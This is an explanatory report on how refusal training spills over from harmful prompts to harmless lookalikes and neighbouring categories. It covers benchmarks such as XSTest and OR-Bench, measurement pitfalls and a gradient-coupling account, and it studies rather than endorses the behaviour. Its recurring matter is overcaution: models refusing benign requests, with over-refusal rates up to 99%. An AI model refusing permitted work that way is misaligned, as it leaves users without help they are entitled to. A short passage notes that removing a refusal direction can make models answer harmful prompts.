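# Confining learned refusal in language models to target classes of prompts

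## What does it mean to confine refusal to a class of prompts?

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with violence, and to answer the rest. The training works from examples, and refusal often spreads to requests that the developer wanted the model to answer. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, followed three prompts through such training. One asks about the process for terminating people the user doesn't like, one asks how to eliminate jobs at a company, and one asks what happens when a hurricane forms. The researchers count the prompt about terminating people as harmful, so the model should refuse it and answer the other two. (The label rests on reading "terminating" as killing. An irritable manager could type the same sentence and mean dismissal.)

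The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. Its training data contained 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. Refusal probability is the total probability that a model gives to a fixed list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", whether or not it outputs one. During training, this probability rose on all three prompts. For ordinary prompts it reached about 10% in the early and middle phases, so the model still described hurricanes but was more likely to refuse than before. On larger sets of prompts, the effect was visible in the outputs. Two bigger models given the same training responded safely to over 90% of harmful prompts, but also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that merely looked harmful.

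### Classes and spillover

The *target class* is the set of prompts that the developer wants the model to learn to refuse. A *neighbouring class* is a set of prompts that resemble the target class but that the model should go on treating as before. *Spillover* is a rise in refusal on a neighbouring class that results from training refusal on the target class. If $B_0(x)$ is the probability that the model refuses prompt $x$ before training and $B_1(x)$ the probability afterwards, the spillover on a neighbouring class $N$ is the average change:

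$$\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N}\big(B_1(x) - B_0(x)\big)$$

Some papers use "spillover" more broadly. *Containing Spillover with Minimal Supervision* (Clarke, 2025) uses it for any effect that training in one context has on a model's predictions in others. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) measures it as half the mean squared change in a model's outputs on other data. Unlike the definition above, this measure does not distinguish a rise in refusal from a fall, and it includes changes unrelated to refusal.

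*Over-refusal* is refusal of a harmless prompt. Spillover is one cause, but a model can over-refuse before anyone trains it on a new target class. Spillover can also affect prompts that few people would call harmless. In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) strengthened the refusal of crime prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, and its refusal rate on a small set of unsafe health prompts rose from 50% to 90%. An operator who wanted to change only the model's behaviour on crime would count that increase as spillover, but might not mind it.

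Most research concerns *borderline prompts*, harmless prompts that look harmful. The stock example is a question about how to kill a Python process. Lu and colleagues call these prompts "seemingly toxic". *Just Enough Shifts* (Dabas, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "pseudo-harmful", and *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses "over-refusal samples".

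Which prompts count as neighbours depends on what the training prompts have in common. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) shows this with five versions of a training set of 256 harmful prompts. Each version has its own keyword and puts a refusal statement only before the roughly 51 responses whose prompts contain it. Each model then complied less often with harmless lookalikes that contained its own keyword, but about as often as before with the other lookalikes. The pattern held for all five keywords, though each had only fifty test prompts.

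*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that refusal declined gradually, whereas in the keyword experiment it was either on or off. The researchers removed the harmful part from training prompts and kept the harmless remainder, such as an innocent event or a phrase that asks for help. A trained Llama 2 model refused many of these remainders, but it refused less often the further they were rephrased from the original training prompts.

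### Harmful lookalikes and single categories

Work on confining refusal addresses two versions of the problem. In the lookalike version, the target class is harmful prompts in general and the neighbours are borderline prompts. Everyone roughly agrees that models should refuse harmful prompts, but these are hard to tell apart from borderline prompts that share their vocabulary and phrasing.

In the category version, the target class is one kind of harm, topic or task, and the neighbours are the other kinds. Kasliwal and colleagues use five categories: crime, hate, health advice, legal opinion and sexual content. Before any editing, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 61.8% of the hate prompts but only 4.4% of the legal ones. A developer who wants the model to stop giving legal opinions therefore has to build up a refusal that barely exists. General harmfulness is of little help in distinguishing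 legal prompts from their neighbours, because most users would think the subject harmless.

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) states the category version in symbols. Let $\Omega$ be all prompts on a topic, in this case politics, and let $H$ be the subset that a particular deployment should refuse, in this case requests for manipulation, propaganda or targeted persuasion. Ideally, the model refuses every prompt in $H$, written $T(x) = 1$, and answers the rest of $\Omega$, written $T(x) = 0$. A real model with weights $\theta$ refuses with probability $B_\theta(x)$, which usually falls gradually from inside $H$ to outside it. To study this boundary, the researchers built pairs of prompts on the same subject that differ only in intent, one to refuse and one to answer. The lookalike version also arises to some extent in this setting, since a question about how campaign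 messages work can closely resemble a request to write a deceptive one.

Which prompts a model should refuse is a policy choice. López-Ávila and colleagues give the example of a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant that share one underlying model but need different boundaries. Existing safety classifiers may not have a category that matches the chosen boundary. For example, the elections category of LlamaGuard-3, a widely used classifier, covers false information about electoral systems but not persuasion.

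### Training a model to refuse

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues the training of an existing model on pairs of prompts and responses. To teach refusal, a developer pairs prompts from the target class with refusals and usually mixes in ordinary prompts with ordinary answers. The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it knows. For a prompt $x$ and a desired response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the loss is

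$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token, given the prompt and the response so far. If the model gives the next token of the refusal a probability of 0.01, that token adds 4.6 to the loss; at a probability of 0.9 it adds about 0.1.

The *gradient* of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. A training step changes each weight by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss on the current example. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a step that makes refusal more likely on one prompt also changes the model's outputs on others, by an amount that depends on how the prompts' gradients compare.

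Developers rely on refusal generalizing to prompts outside the training data. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which making refusals about 5% of the training pairs was often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts, nearly all of which the model had never seen. A model that refused only the exact wordings in its training data would have no spillover, but it would be useless. Developers want the model to refuse throughout the target class and nowhere else, but the only information the SFT loss provides about where the class ends comes from whatever answered prompts the training data includes.

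### Hidden states and the refusal direction

A language model processes a prompt in a stack of layers. Each token starts as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and every layer adds to it. In the notation of Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, layer $l$ changes the vector $\mathbf{x}_i$ of token $i$ in two steps:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)})$$

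For each token, the attention step brings in information from that token and the ones before it. The MLP step, a small neural network, then processes each token separately. The vector at a given token and layer is a *hidden state*. Researchers who study refusal usually use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, because only that position can draw on the whole prompt and the model computes the first token of its response from it. In chat models, the last token often belongs to the marker that closes the user's turn.

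This report often uses two measures of how similar two vectors are. The *inner product* multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. *Cosine similarity* divides the inner product by the product of the vectors' lengths. For example, $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$ each have length 5. Their inner product is $12 + 12 = 24$, and their cosine similarity is $24/(5 \times 5) = 0.96$. Doubling the first vector to $(6, 8)$ doubles the inner product to 48 but leaves the cosine similarity at 0.96, because the vector still points in the same direction. The vectors $(3, 4)$ and $(-4, 3)$ are at right angles, so both measures are 0.

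The *refusal direction* is the difference between the mean hidden state of refused prompts and the mean hidden state of answered ones. Researchers often use harmful prompts in place of refused ones and harmless prompts in place of answered ones; Dabas and colleagues computed the direction from 64 of each. If hidden states had only two entries, and refused prompts averaged $(5, 2)$ and answered prompts averaged $(1, 2)$, the refusal direction would be $(4, 0)$. A prompt at $(3, 7)$ would lie halfway between the two groups along that direction, because its second entry has no effect on its position there. Adding the direction to a model's hidden states can make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it can make the model answer harmful ones.

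Earlier work treated refusal as controlled by one such direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that work independently of one another, as well as cones of vectors in which every direction affects refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 11 directions for different categories of refusal in Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. A difference of means is best treated as a convenient summary of refusal, which involves more than one direction.

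Those parts still overlap a great deal across kinds of harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) computes a separate refusal direction for each harm category. The direction for hate, harassment and violence has an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the directions for the other categories. The paper also extracts directions for harmfulness itself, from a different position in the prompt, and the same average for these is only 0.6. So the model separates kinds of harm better than it separates the refusals they lead to. This suggests that strengthening refusal for one category will easily strengthen it for all, though it doesn't prove that confining refusal to one category must fail.

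### Low-rank fine-tuning

Updating every weight of a large model is expensive, so many of the experiments use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, which Lu and colleagues used, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead, or 0.4% as many. A low rank makes the update small to store and quick to train, but it does not limit which prompts the update affects.

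### Two ways to fail

A model can refuse too widely, rejecting prompts in neighbouring classes, or too narrowly, still answering prompts in the target class. Either error is easy to avoid on its own, because refusing every prompt prevents the second and leaving out the refusal training prevents the first.

Kasliwal and colleagues saw the first of these extremes with LoRA. They fine-tuned six models on each of their five categories, each time using about 700 harmful prompts paired with refusals and no prompts paired with answers. The thirty resulting models refused 93% to 100% of the harmful test prompts. They also refused between 18.6% and 99.2% of ordinary harmless instructions, which a test with only harmful prompts would not have shown.

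The results of López-Ávila and colleagues are harder to dismiss as an artefact of a crude training method. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. Refusal in the target class rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, and the average rate of unsafe responses on three general safety tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But refusal also rose from 2% to 74% on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, which is a spillover of 72 percentage points.

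Reducing either wrongful refusals or harmful answers tends to increase the other. In a separate comparison, the same researchers added harmless political prompts from near the boundary to the training data. Refusal of held-out harmless prompts near the boundary dropped from 32.94% to 4.16%, but refusal of their harmful counterparts also dropped, from 91.88% to 87.72%. Most deployers would probably accept that tradeoff.

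The exchange can be much worse. Kasliwal and colleagues also computed a change to the weights of Gemma-3-4B-IT that promotes refusal of health advice, and added it to the model at increasing strengths:

| Strength of the weight change | Health prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| 1.0 | 47.2% | 4.2% |
| 1.5 | 89.0% | 40.2% |
| 2.0 | 99.0% | 89.2% |

No setting in the table makes the model reliably decline health questions while remaining useful for other things. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes a similar limit for politics, using a method that adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. The method reached 72% refusal on political prompts with a modest rise in refusal on general ones, but pushing towards 100% made the model refuse most general prompts too.

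Changing a single setting can reduce refusals on neighbouring prompts while also reducing them on the target class, so a low refusal rate on neighbours means little without the rate on the target class. A fair comparison brings the methods to about the same refusal rate on the target class and then compares their rates on neighbours. Kasliwal and colleagues did this for crime prompts on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two ways of editing the weights refused 86.0% and 83.6% of the crime prompts, but 15.4% and 2.6% of the harmless prompts, so the second method was clearly more selective. However, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, and a model that answers those may still refuse a novelist's question about burglary.

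## How is spillover measured?

To measure spillover, researchers run a model on the same prompts before and after refusal training and compare how often it refuses them. They need prompts from the target class, borderline prompts and ordinary prompts. Suppose that training changes the refusal rates like this (the numbers are invented):

| Prompts | Refused before | Refused after | Change | Change per point gained on the target class |
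|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | 40% | 90% | 50 points | |
| Borderline | 5% | 25% | 20 points | 0.40 |
| Ordinary | 1% | 2% | 1 point | 0.02 |

Training raised the refusal rate on borderline prompts from 5% to 25%, a spillover of 20 points. The spillover on ordinary prompts was 1 point. Refusal on the target class rose by 50 points, so each extra point of wanted refusal came with 0.4 points of unwanted refusal on borderline prompts.

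These rates are a special case of the average that defines spillover. Researchers usually use *greedy decoding*, in which the model picks the most probable token at every step. The model then gives each prompt one fixed response, so $B(x)$ is either 0 or 1, and its average is the share of prompts that the model refuses.

Testing only ordinary prompts can miss a large effect. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of attaching a blank image to a request. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 2% of ordinary instructions with or without the image, but the image raised its refusal rate on borderline prompts from 12% to 63%. The cause was an image rather than training, but a developer who tests a newly trained model only on ordinary instructions could miss spillover in the same way. The paper also compared responses prompt by prompt. This comparison is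 useful because a 20-point rise in the refusal rate could mean 20 newly refused prompts in every hundred, or 30 newly refused and 10 newly answered.

### Sets of borderline prompts

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 harmless prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten ways in which a harmless prompt can resemble a harmful one. Some use a word with two senses, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others ask about violence in a video game, the meaning of an alarming term, or the private details of a fictional character. The researchers then changed as few words as possible to make 200 harmful counterparts, so that killing a Python process became killing a person. (Lu and colleagues count 300 harmful prompts in the set, which does not match the original paper.)

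XSTest is good at showing whether a model refuses harmless prompts because they contain an alarming word. But its prompts are short English questions, and by 2024 models such as Llama-3-70B could answer nearly all of them. Röttger and colleagues, who created the test, warn that although failing it reveals a weakness, passing it proves little. Easy prompts can still expose spillover, as when training against political manipulation raised the refusal rate on XSTest to 74%.

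*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of prompts to get a much larger set. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories. It then rewrote each one as five prompts that were supposed to be harmless but likely to trigger a refusal. One example it was given turns a question about breaking into a house into a plea from someone who has lost their keys. Three other models voted on whether each new prompt was harmless. They sometimes flagged a prompt because of a single word, so another model with few safety restrictions answered the flagged prompts. A flagged prompt still entered the set if the three voting models judged the answer safe.

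This produced 80,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers added 600 harmful ones for contrast. They also released a "hard" subset of 1,319 harmless prompts, each of which at least three large models had refused. Models refused far more of the hard subset than of the full harmless set: 91.0% versus 9.0% for Claude 3 Opus, and 37.7% versus 2.2% for Llama-3-70B. Both models had helped to select the hard prompts by refusing them, which inflates their refusal rates on that subset. The hard subset is useful for comparing a model before and after training, but it is a poor measure of how often users meet a refusal.

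The labels in OR-Bench are mostly sound. Two experts reviewed the hard subset and flagged 38 prompts (2.9%), of which the researchers considered about nine debatable. The voting models labelled 93% of a sample of 100 prompts correctly, against 94% for a human expert. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the correct label was the majority of five votes, including the models' joint vote and the expert's. Some prompts are also hard to call harmless, such as one that asks for misleading information about marginalized communities "that I should be aware of".

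*Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced OKTest, a set of harmless questions that contain sensitive words. GPT-4 wrote the questions using a list of more than a thousand such words, and the researchers checked the questions by hand and corrected some of the grammar. The set has 300 test prompts and another 50 held out. The questions often have little in common with harmful prompts beyond a sensitive word.

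Lu and colleagues also use two other sets:

- **PHTest** has 3,269 prompts, which a text-generation tool called AutoDAN wrote and GPT-4 checked. The method tailors prompts to a particular model, so they reflect that model's weak spots.
- **CoCoNot** supplies 379 harmless prompts. Its makers wrote seed prompts by hand, expanded them with GPT-4, and had both models and people check the results. The project behind it also covers requests that a model should decline for reasons other than harm, such as incomplete ones.

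FalseReject is a further collection, built from graphs of related entities. Researchers have used it to train models to answer borderline prompts.

A prompt can also pair a harmless task with alarming text. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) asked a model to translate a question about making chlorine gas, or to classify the sentiment of a question about killing someone. These prompts contain a harmful request word for word, so they test whether the model can identify what the user wants done with the text.

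Measuring spillover from one harm category to another requires harmful prompts sorted by category, with refusal rates for every category before and after training. None of these sets of harmless prompts can be used for that.

### Matching refusal on the target class

Models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two rates, where 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order on both. Between the March 2023 and January 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusal of harmless prompts in the hard subset fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, while the share of harmful prompts that the model answered rose from 5.3% to 37.9%. A test with only harmless prompts would have missed that rise.

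Spillover can be measured as the increase in refusals of borderline prompts divided by the increase in refusals of harmful ones. Cui and colleagues gave several models a standing instruction to be helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate then rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 on borderline ones, a ratio of about 1.6. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20 and 10 points, a ratio of 0.5.

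The ratio of the rise in refusal of harmless prompts to the rise in refusal of target prompts depends on how strongly a method is applied. When Kasliwal and colleagues strengthened the refusal of health advice in Gemma-3-4B-IT, the first increase in strength added 0.11 points of refusal on harmless prompts for each point gained on the target class, the next added 0.86 and the last added 4.9. Two equally good methods could therefore have very different ratios if one researcher stopped at 47% refusal of the target class and another at 99%.

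Comparing methods at the same refusal rate on the target class avoids this problem. Kasliwal and colleagues tune each method on a separate set of harmful prompts to bring the rates together, but in some of their comparisons the rates still differ widely. For crime prompts on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one method refused 41.2% of the target class and 0.6% of harmless prompts, while another refused 87.4% and 18.4%, so neither is clearly better. When methods can't reach the same rate, running each at several strengths and comparing the whole curves is more informative.

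Researchers also have to agree on what they are matching. Lu and colleagues use the *defence success rate*, the share of responses to harmful prompts that a classifier judges safe. A vague or garbled answer can count as safe without being a refusal. The rate also depends on the classifier. On the same five models, OpenAI's moderation service gave safety scores 9 to 15 points higher than Meta's Llama Guard. Lu and colleagues say that the ranking of methods stayed the same, but the second and third methods swapped places, with a one-point gap between them under each classifier.

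### What counts as a refusal

The *compliance rate* is the share of harmless prompts that get a substantive answer. Many responses mix refusal with an answer, so the rate depends on how those are counted. For example, when asked how to kill time at an airport, a Llama 2 model declined to promote harmful activities and then suggested ways to pass the time. Röttger and colleagues call this partial refusal. With its original system prompt, the model fully refused 38% of the harmless XSTest prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Its compliance rate was therefore 62% if partial refusals count as compliance and 40.4% if they don't.

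A model can also fail to answer without saying that it won't. Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge to sort responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which offer an alternative but leave the original question unanswered. They counted both kinds of refusal, which seems right for spillover, since the user gets no answer either way.

The simplest way to count refusals is a keyword filter, which looks for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". It misses many indirect refusals. On samples of responses from six models, GPT-4 always counted more refusals than the filter did, by 0.2 to 5.5 points. Filters also count some replies that aren't refusals. Röttger and colleagues report that their filter counted a reply to a question about a dead hamster as a refusal because the reply began by saying sorry for the loss.

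Changes in how models refuse are making some filters obsolete. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, examined refusals of harmful prompts by 16 models. About 10% were implicit, with no phrase that directly declined the request. In early 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic models apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was 0% to 4%. A filter that relies on apologies would miss nearly all of those recent refusals. This is a particular problem for measuring spillover because refusal training can change a model's wording, and with it the size of the filter's error. The error then doesn't cancel out, as a constant error would, when a researcher subtracts the refusal rate before training from the rate after it.

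Model judges are more flexible, but they also make mistakes. Human annotators found that a Mistral model with safety instructions fully refused 87.5% of harmful XSTest prompts and partially refused 9%. GPT-4 classified 67.5% of the responses as full refusals and 1% as partial refusals, while a keyword filter counted 67% as refusals. Both automatic methods still ranked the five models in the same order as the annotators on harmless prompts. Newer judges seem better. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 agreed with human labels on 95 of 100 responses when deciding whether a model had complied, but those responses were all to harmful prompts, so the result may not carry over to borderline ones.

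Lu and colleagues scored the same responses with a keyword filter, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. The responses came from Qwen2.5-1.5B after ordinary refusal training and after four attempts to reduce over-refusal. One attempt added XSTest prompts with answers to the training data. Surgical and SCANS edit hidden states while the model runs, and DCR is the researchers' own contrastive method. The instruments disagreed most on OKTest:

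| Training or method | Compliance, keyword filter | Compliance, GPT-4o | Compliance, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 75% | 84% | 76% |
| With XSTest prompts added | 76% | 86% | 79% |
| Surgical | 78% | 74% | 90% |
| SCANS | 84% | 86% | 89% |
| DCR | 86% | 94% | 94% |

DCR comes first on this set with all three instruments, but the size of its gain over ordinary refusal training varies, from 10 points with GPT-4o and 11 with the filter to 18 with GPT-5.1. Surgical comes last with GPT-4o and second with GPT-5.1. Without human labels, we can't tell which judge is right. On the other four sets, the three scores for any one method differ by at most 9 points.

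### Refusal probability

A count of refusals changes only when a model's response changes. Refusal probability can pick up smaller movements. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the list of refusal phrases, Lu and colleagues' measure is

$$R_\theta(x) = \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \; \prod_{k=1}^{|s|} \pi_\theta(s_k \mid x, s_{<k})$$

Here $|s|$ is the number of tokens in the phrase $s$, and $s_k$ is its token in position $k$. Suppose the model has a 0.2 probability of starting its response with "I" and a 0.5 probability of following it with "cannot". The phrase "I cannot" then has probability 0.1. If the only other phrase on the list, "Sorry", has probability 0.02, the refusal probability is 0.12.

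Suppose training raises the total probability of refusal phrases to 0.35, while "Sure" remains the most probable first token at 0.4. Under greedy decoding the model still answers, so counting refusals would reveal no spillover. But many chat services sample tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and the model would then begin with a refusal phrase about a third of the time.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. When Cui and colleagues made the choice of tokens more random, refusal on the hard subset barely changed, falling from 96.2% to 95.5% for Claude 3 Haiku and from 87.4% to 85.5% for Llama-2-7B. But those models were already refusing most of the prompts, so the result is weak evidence about prompts where refusal is slightly less likely than an answer. The early rise on ordinary prompts may also be specific to small models. When Lu and colleagues repeated their three-prompt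 experiment on two larger models, the refusal probability for the hurricane question fluctuated only slightly.

The measure depends heavily on the list. The list includes "No,", which might also begin a correct answer to a yes-or-no question. It also includes both "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with", so the formula counts a response twice if it begins with the longer phrase. The measure misses refusals worded any other way, and if the model learns a new way to refuse during training, the refusal probability could fall while actual refusals rise. The measure works best for tracking one model on fixed prompts during training, alongside a count of actual refusals.

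### Reused and unrepresentative prompts

A good score means less if the model was trained on the test prompts. Lu and colleagues used the 250 harmless XSTest prompts in DCR's contrastive training and then tested the model on the same 250. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, DCR's compliance rate exceeded that of ordinary refusal training by 25 points on XSTest, but by only 10 or 11 points on the other four sets. The researchers acknowledge the overlap, and the smaller figures are more reliable. Their comparison of refusal probabilities with and without DCR also takes its borderline prompts from XSTest, so it does not show that the refusal probability stays low on new prompts.

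Small differences can mislead even on fresh prompts. If a model's true refusal rate is 25%, a random sample of 250 prompts will often give a figure up to 5 points too high or too low. Reporting errors can be larger. For what appears to be the same DCR run, Lu and colleagues give the OR-Bench compliance rate as 0.83 in their main results and 0.93 in two later tables. The lower figure fits better with runs of other lengths, which scored between 0.80 and 0.85, but DCR beats SCANS, which scored 0.87, only if the higher figure is correct.

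Developers publish refusal rates for their own models, but outsiders often can't check them. Cui and colleagues note that developers of models such as Llama 3 have replaced XSTest with private test sets. Independent tests on public prompts are easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues used text prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset and found refusal rates of 12% for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini, 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 16% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

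Those figures come from the first 100 prompts in the file, which is sorted by category, so they cover only deception and harassment, two of the ten categories. The category scores that Cui and colleagues published show how much this can skew a result. Llama-3-70B refused 17.9% of the deception prompts and 17.0% of the harassment prompts, but 37.7% of the whole subset, so a sample from the top of the file would understate its over-refusal by more than half. Qwen-1.5-7B would look worse than it is, because it refused 56.1% and 51.0% of the prompts in those categories but 39.2% overall. Zhang and colleagues noticed the problem and repeated their experiment with 30 prompts from each category. They concluded that their first sample had understated how much a blank image increases refusals.

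## Why does training on one class raise refusal on its neighbours?

All prompts share the model's weights, so a training step on one affects the others. For a small step, calculus gives the approximate size of this effect. Extending the calculation to a whole training run gives only a hypothesis about why refusal spreads, and researchers have tested parts of it.

### One training step

Let $r_\theta(x)$ be the logarithm of the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to a refusal of prompt $x$. Training the model to refuse $x$ means raising $r_\theta(x)$, so a training step moves the weights along its gradient:

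$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta \, \nabla r_\theta(x)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Now consider another prompt, $x'$. Each weight changes $r_\theta(x')$ by roughly the amount the weight moved, multiplied by the slope of $r_\theta(x')$ in that weight. Adding this up over all the weights gives an inner product:

$$r_{\theta_{\text{new}}}(x') - r_\theta(x') \approx \eta \, \nabla r_\theta(x') \cdot \nabla r_\theta(x)$$

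This is a *first-order approximation*, because it treats the slopes as constant during the step. Halving the learning rate cuts the error to about a quarter. The inner product measures the *gradient coupling* between the two prompts. If it is positive, training the model to refuse $x$ also makes it more likely to refuse $x'$. If it is zero, the step has almost no effect on $x'$, and if it is negative, the step makes the model less likely to refuse $x'$.

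A model with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose that each prompt has a fixed hidden state with two entries, one for alarming wording and one for harmful intent. The model multiplies each entry by its weight, adds the results to get a score $s$, and refuses with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Both weights start at 0, so the model refuses every prompt with probability 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability of refusal is then half the hidden state. One step with $\eta = 0.1$ on a question about killing a person, whose hidden state is $(1, 1)$, raises both weights to 0.05. The effects on four prompts are:

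| Prompt | Hidden state | Inner product of gradients | Predicted change in log-probability | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a person | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.0500 | 0.0488 |
| Killing a Python process | (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.0250 | 0.0247 |
| Killing time at an airport | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| How hurricanes form | (0, −1) | −0.25 | −0.0250 | −0.0253 |

The predicted increase in refusal for the question about a Python process is half that for the training prompt, although the model never trained on the Python question. The airport question contains the same alarming word, but its second entry cancels the effect of the first.

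### The three-factor formula

A language model chooses among many tokens instead of two actions. It computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, used this structure to analyse how training on one example affects another. Lu and colleagues state the formula as

$$\Delta \log \pi^t(y \mid x') = -\eta \, \mathcal{A}^t(x') \, \mathcal{K}^t(x', x) \, \mathcal{G}^t(x, y) + \mathcal{O}\big(\eta^2 \|\nabla_\theta z(x)\|_{\text{op}}^2\big)$$

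Here $t$ is the training step, $z(x)$ is the list of token scores on prompt $x$, and the last term is the error of the first-order approximation. The derivation starts from the same approximation as before, then uses the chain rule to split each gradient into the effect of the weights on the scores and the effect of the scores on the probabilities or the loss. Grouping these pieces gives three factors.

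$\mathcal{G}^t(x, y)$ is the gap between the model's prediction on the training prompt and the correct prediction. Each token's entry is its current probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.01, its entry is −0.99. Once the probability reaches 0.9, the entry is only −0.1, so the same example has a much weaker effect.

The *empirical neural tangent kernel* $\mathcal{K}^t(x', x)$ is a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the inner product of the gradient of token $i$'s score on $x'$ and the gradient of token $j$'s score on $x$. It measures how much changing one prompt's scores through training also changes the other's.

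$\mathcal{A}^t(x')$ converts changes in scores on $x'$ into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the average change, weighted by the model's current probabilities, from each token's change. If a step raised every token's score by 2, for example, the probabilities would stay the same.

In the two-weight model, the factors for the Python question are 0.5 for $\mathcal{A}$, 1 for $\mathcal{K}$ and −0.5 for $\mathcal{G}$. Their product, multiplied by $-\eta = -0.1$, is 0.025, as in the table.

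The desired response appears only in $\mathcal{G}$, so the same $\mathcal{K}$ can spread refusal from a harmful prompt to a borderline one or answering from an answered prompt to its neighbours. Strong coupling between two prompts makes them hard to treat differently, but the training data determines whether the model becomes more likely to refuse or to answer.

The formula describes how a model predicts one token, but a response has many. Lu and colleagues analyse only the first, citing earlier work which found that it largely determines whether a model refuses. This simplification is reasonable when refusals start with "Sorry", but less so when they start with "I", which can also start an answer.

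### From one step to a whole run

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, illustrates the formula with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A single training step on a picture of a 4 made the network more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, but hardly changed how it classified a 0. Over longer training, the size of $\mathcal{K}$ changed a great deal, but the ranking of which digits most affected which others stayed fairly stable, so the effects of individual steps could build up. These effects faded near the end of training, which suggests that some spillover might also be temporary.

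The argument about refusal depends on this kind of stability in language models too. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland confirmed that relative influence between prompts stays roughly constant during fine-tuning. This finding is weaker than the claim that the first-order approximation holds throughout training. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier work assumed the stronger claim without measuring how closely real fine-tuning fits it.

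The steps in real training also differ from those in the formula. Lu and colleagues trained on batches of 128 examples with AdamW, a common training algorithm that scales each weight's step according to its recent gradients. With this scaling, a step on one prompt can affect another even when their gradients are at right angles, so the plain inner product is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

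### Measurements on harmful and borderline prompts

If harmful and borderline prompts are strongly coupled, refusal should rise on both during training. Lu and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Before refusal training, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered most of the harmful and borderline XSTest prompts. As it learned to refuse the harmful ones, its compliance on the borderline ones fell sharply, and its refusal probability also rose on 300 ordinary prompts. In the two larger models, refusal rates on whole sets of harmful and borderline prompts rose together, and the refusal probabilities for the questions about terminating people and eliminating jobs rose and fell together.

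These observations fit the gradient account, but also a simpler one in which the model becomes more likely to start any response with a refusal phrase. To measure coupling directly, the researchers estimated $\mathcal{K}$ between prompts, using 25 harmful and 25 borderline prompts from XSTest and 25 ordinary instructions, and averaged its size for each pair of classes. Coupling between harmful and borderline prompts was high and stayed fairly stable throughout refusal training. The researchers conclude that ordinary supervised fine-tuning does not remove the similarity between the two classes, so refusal inevitably rises somewhat on borderline prompts.

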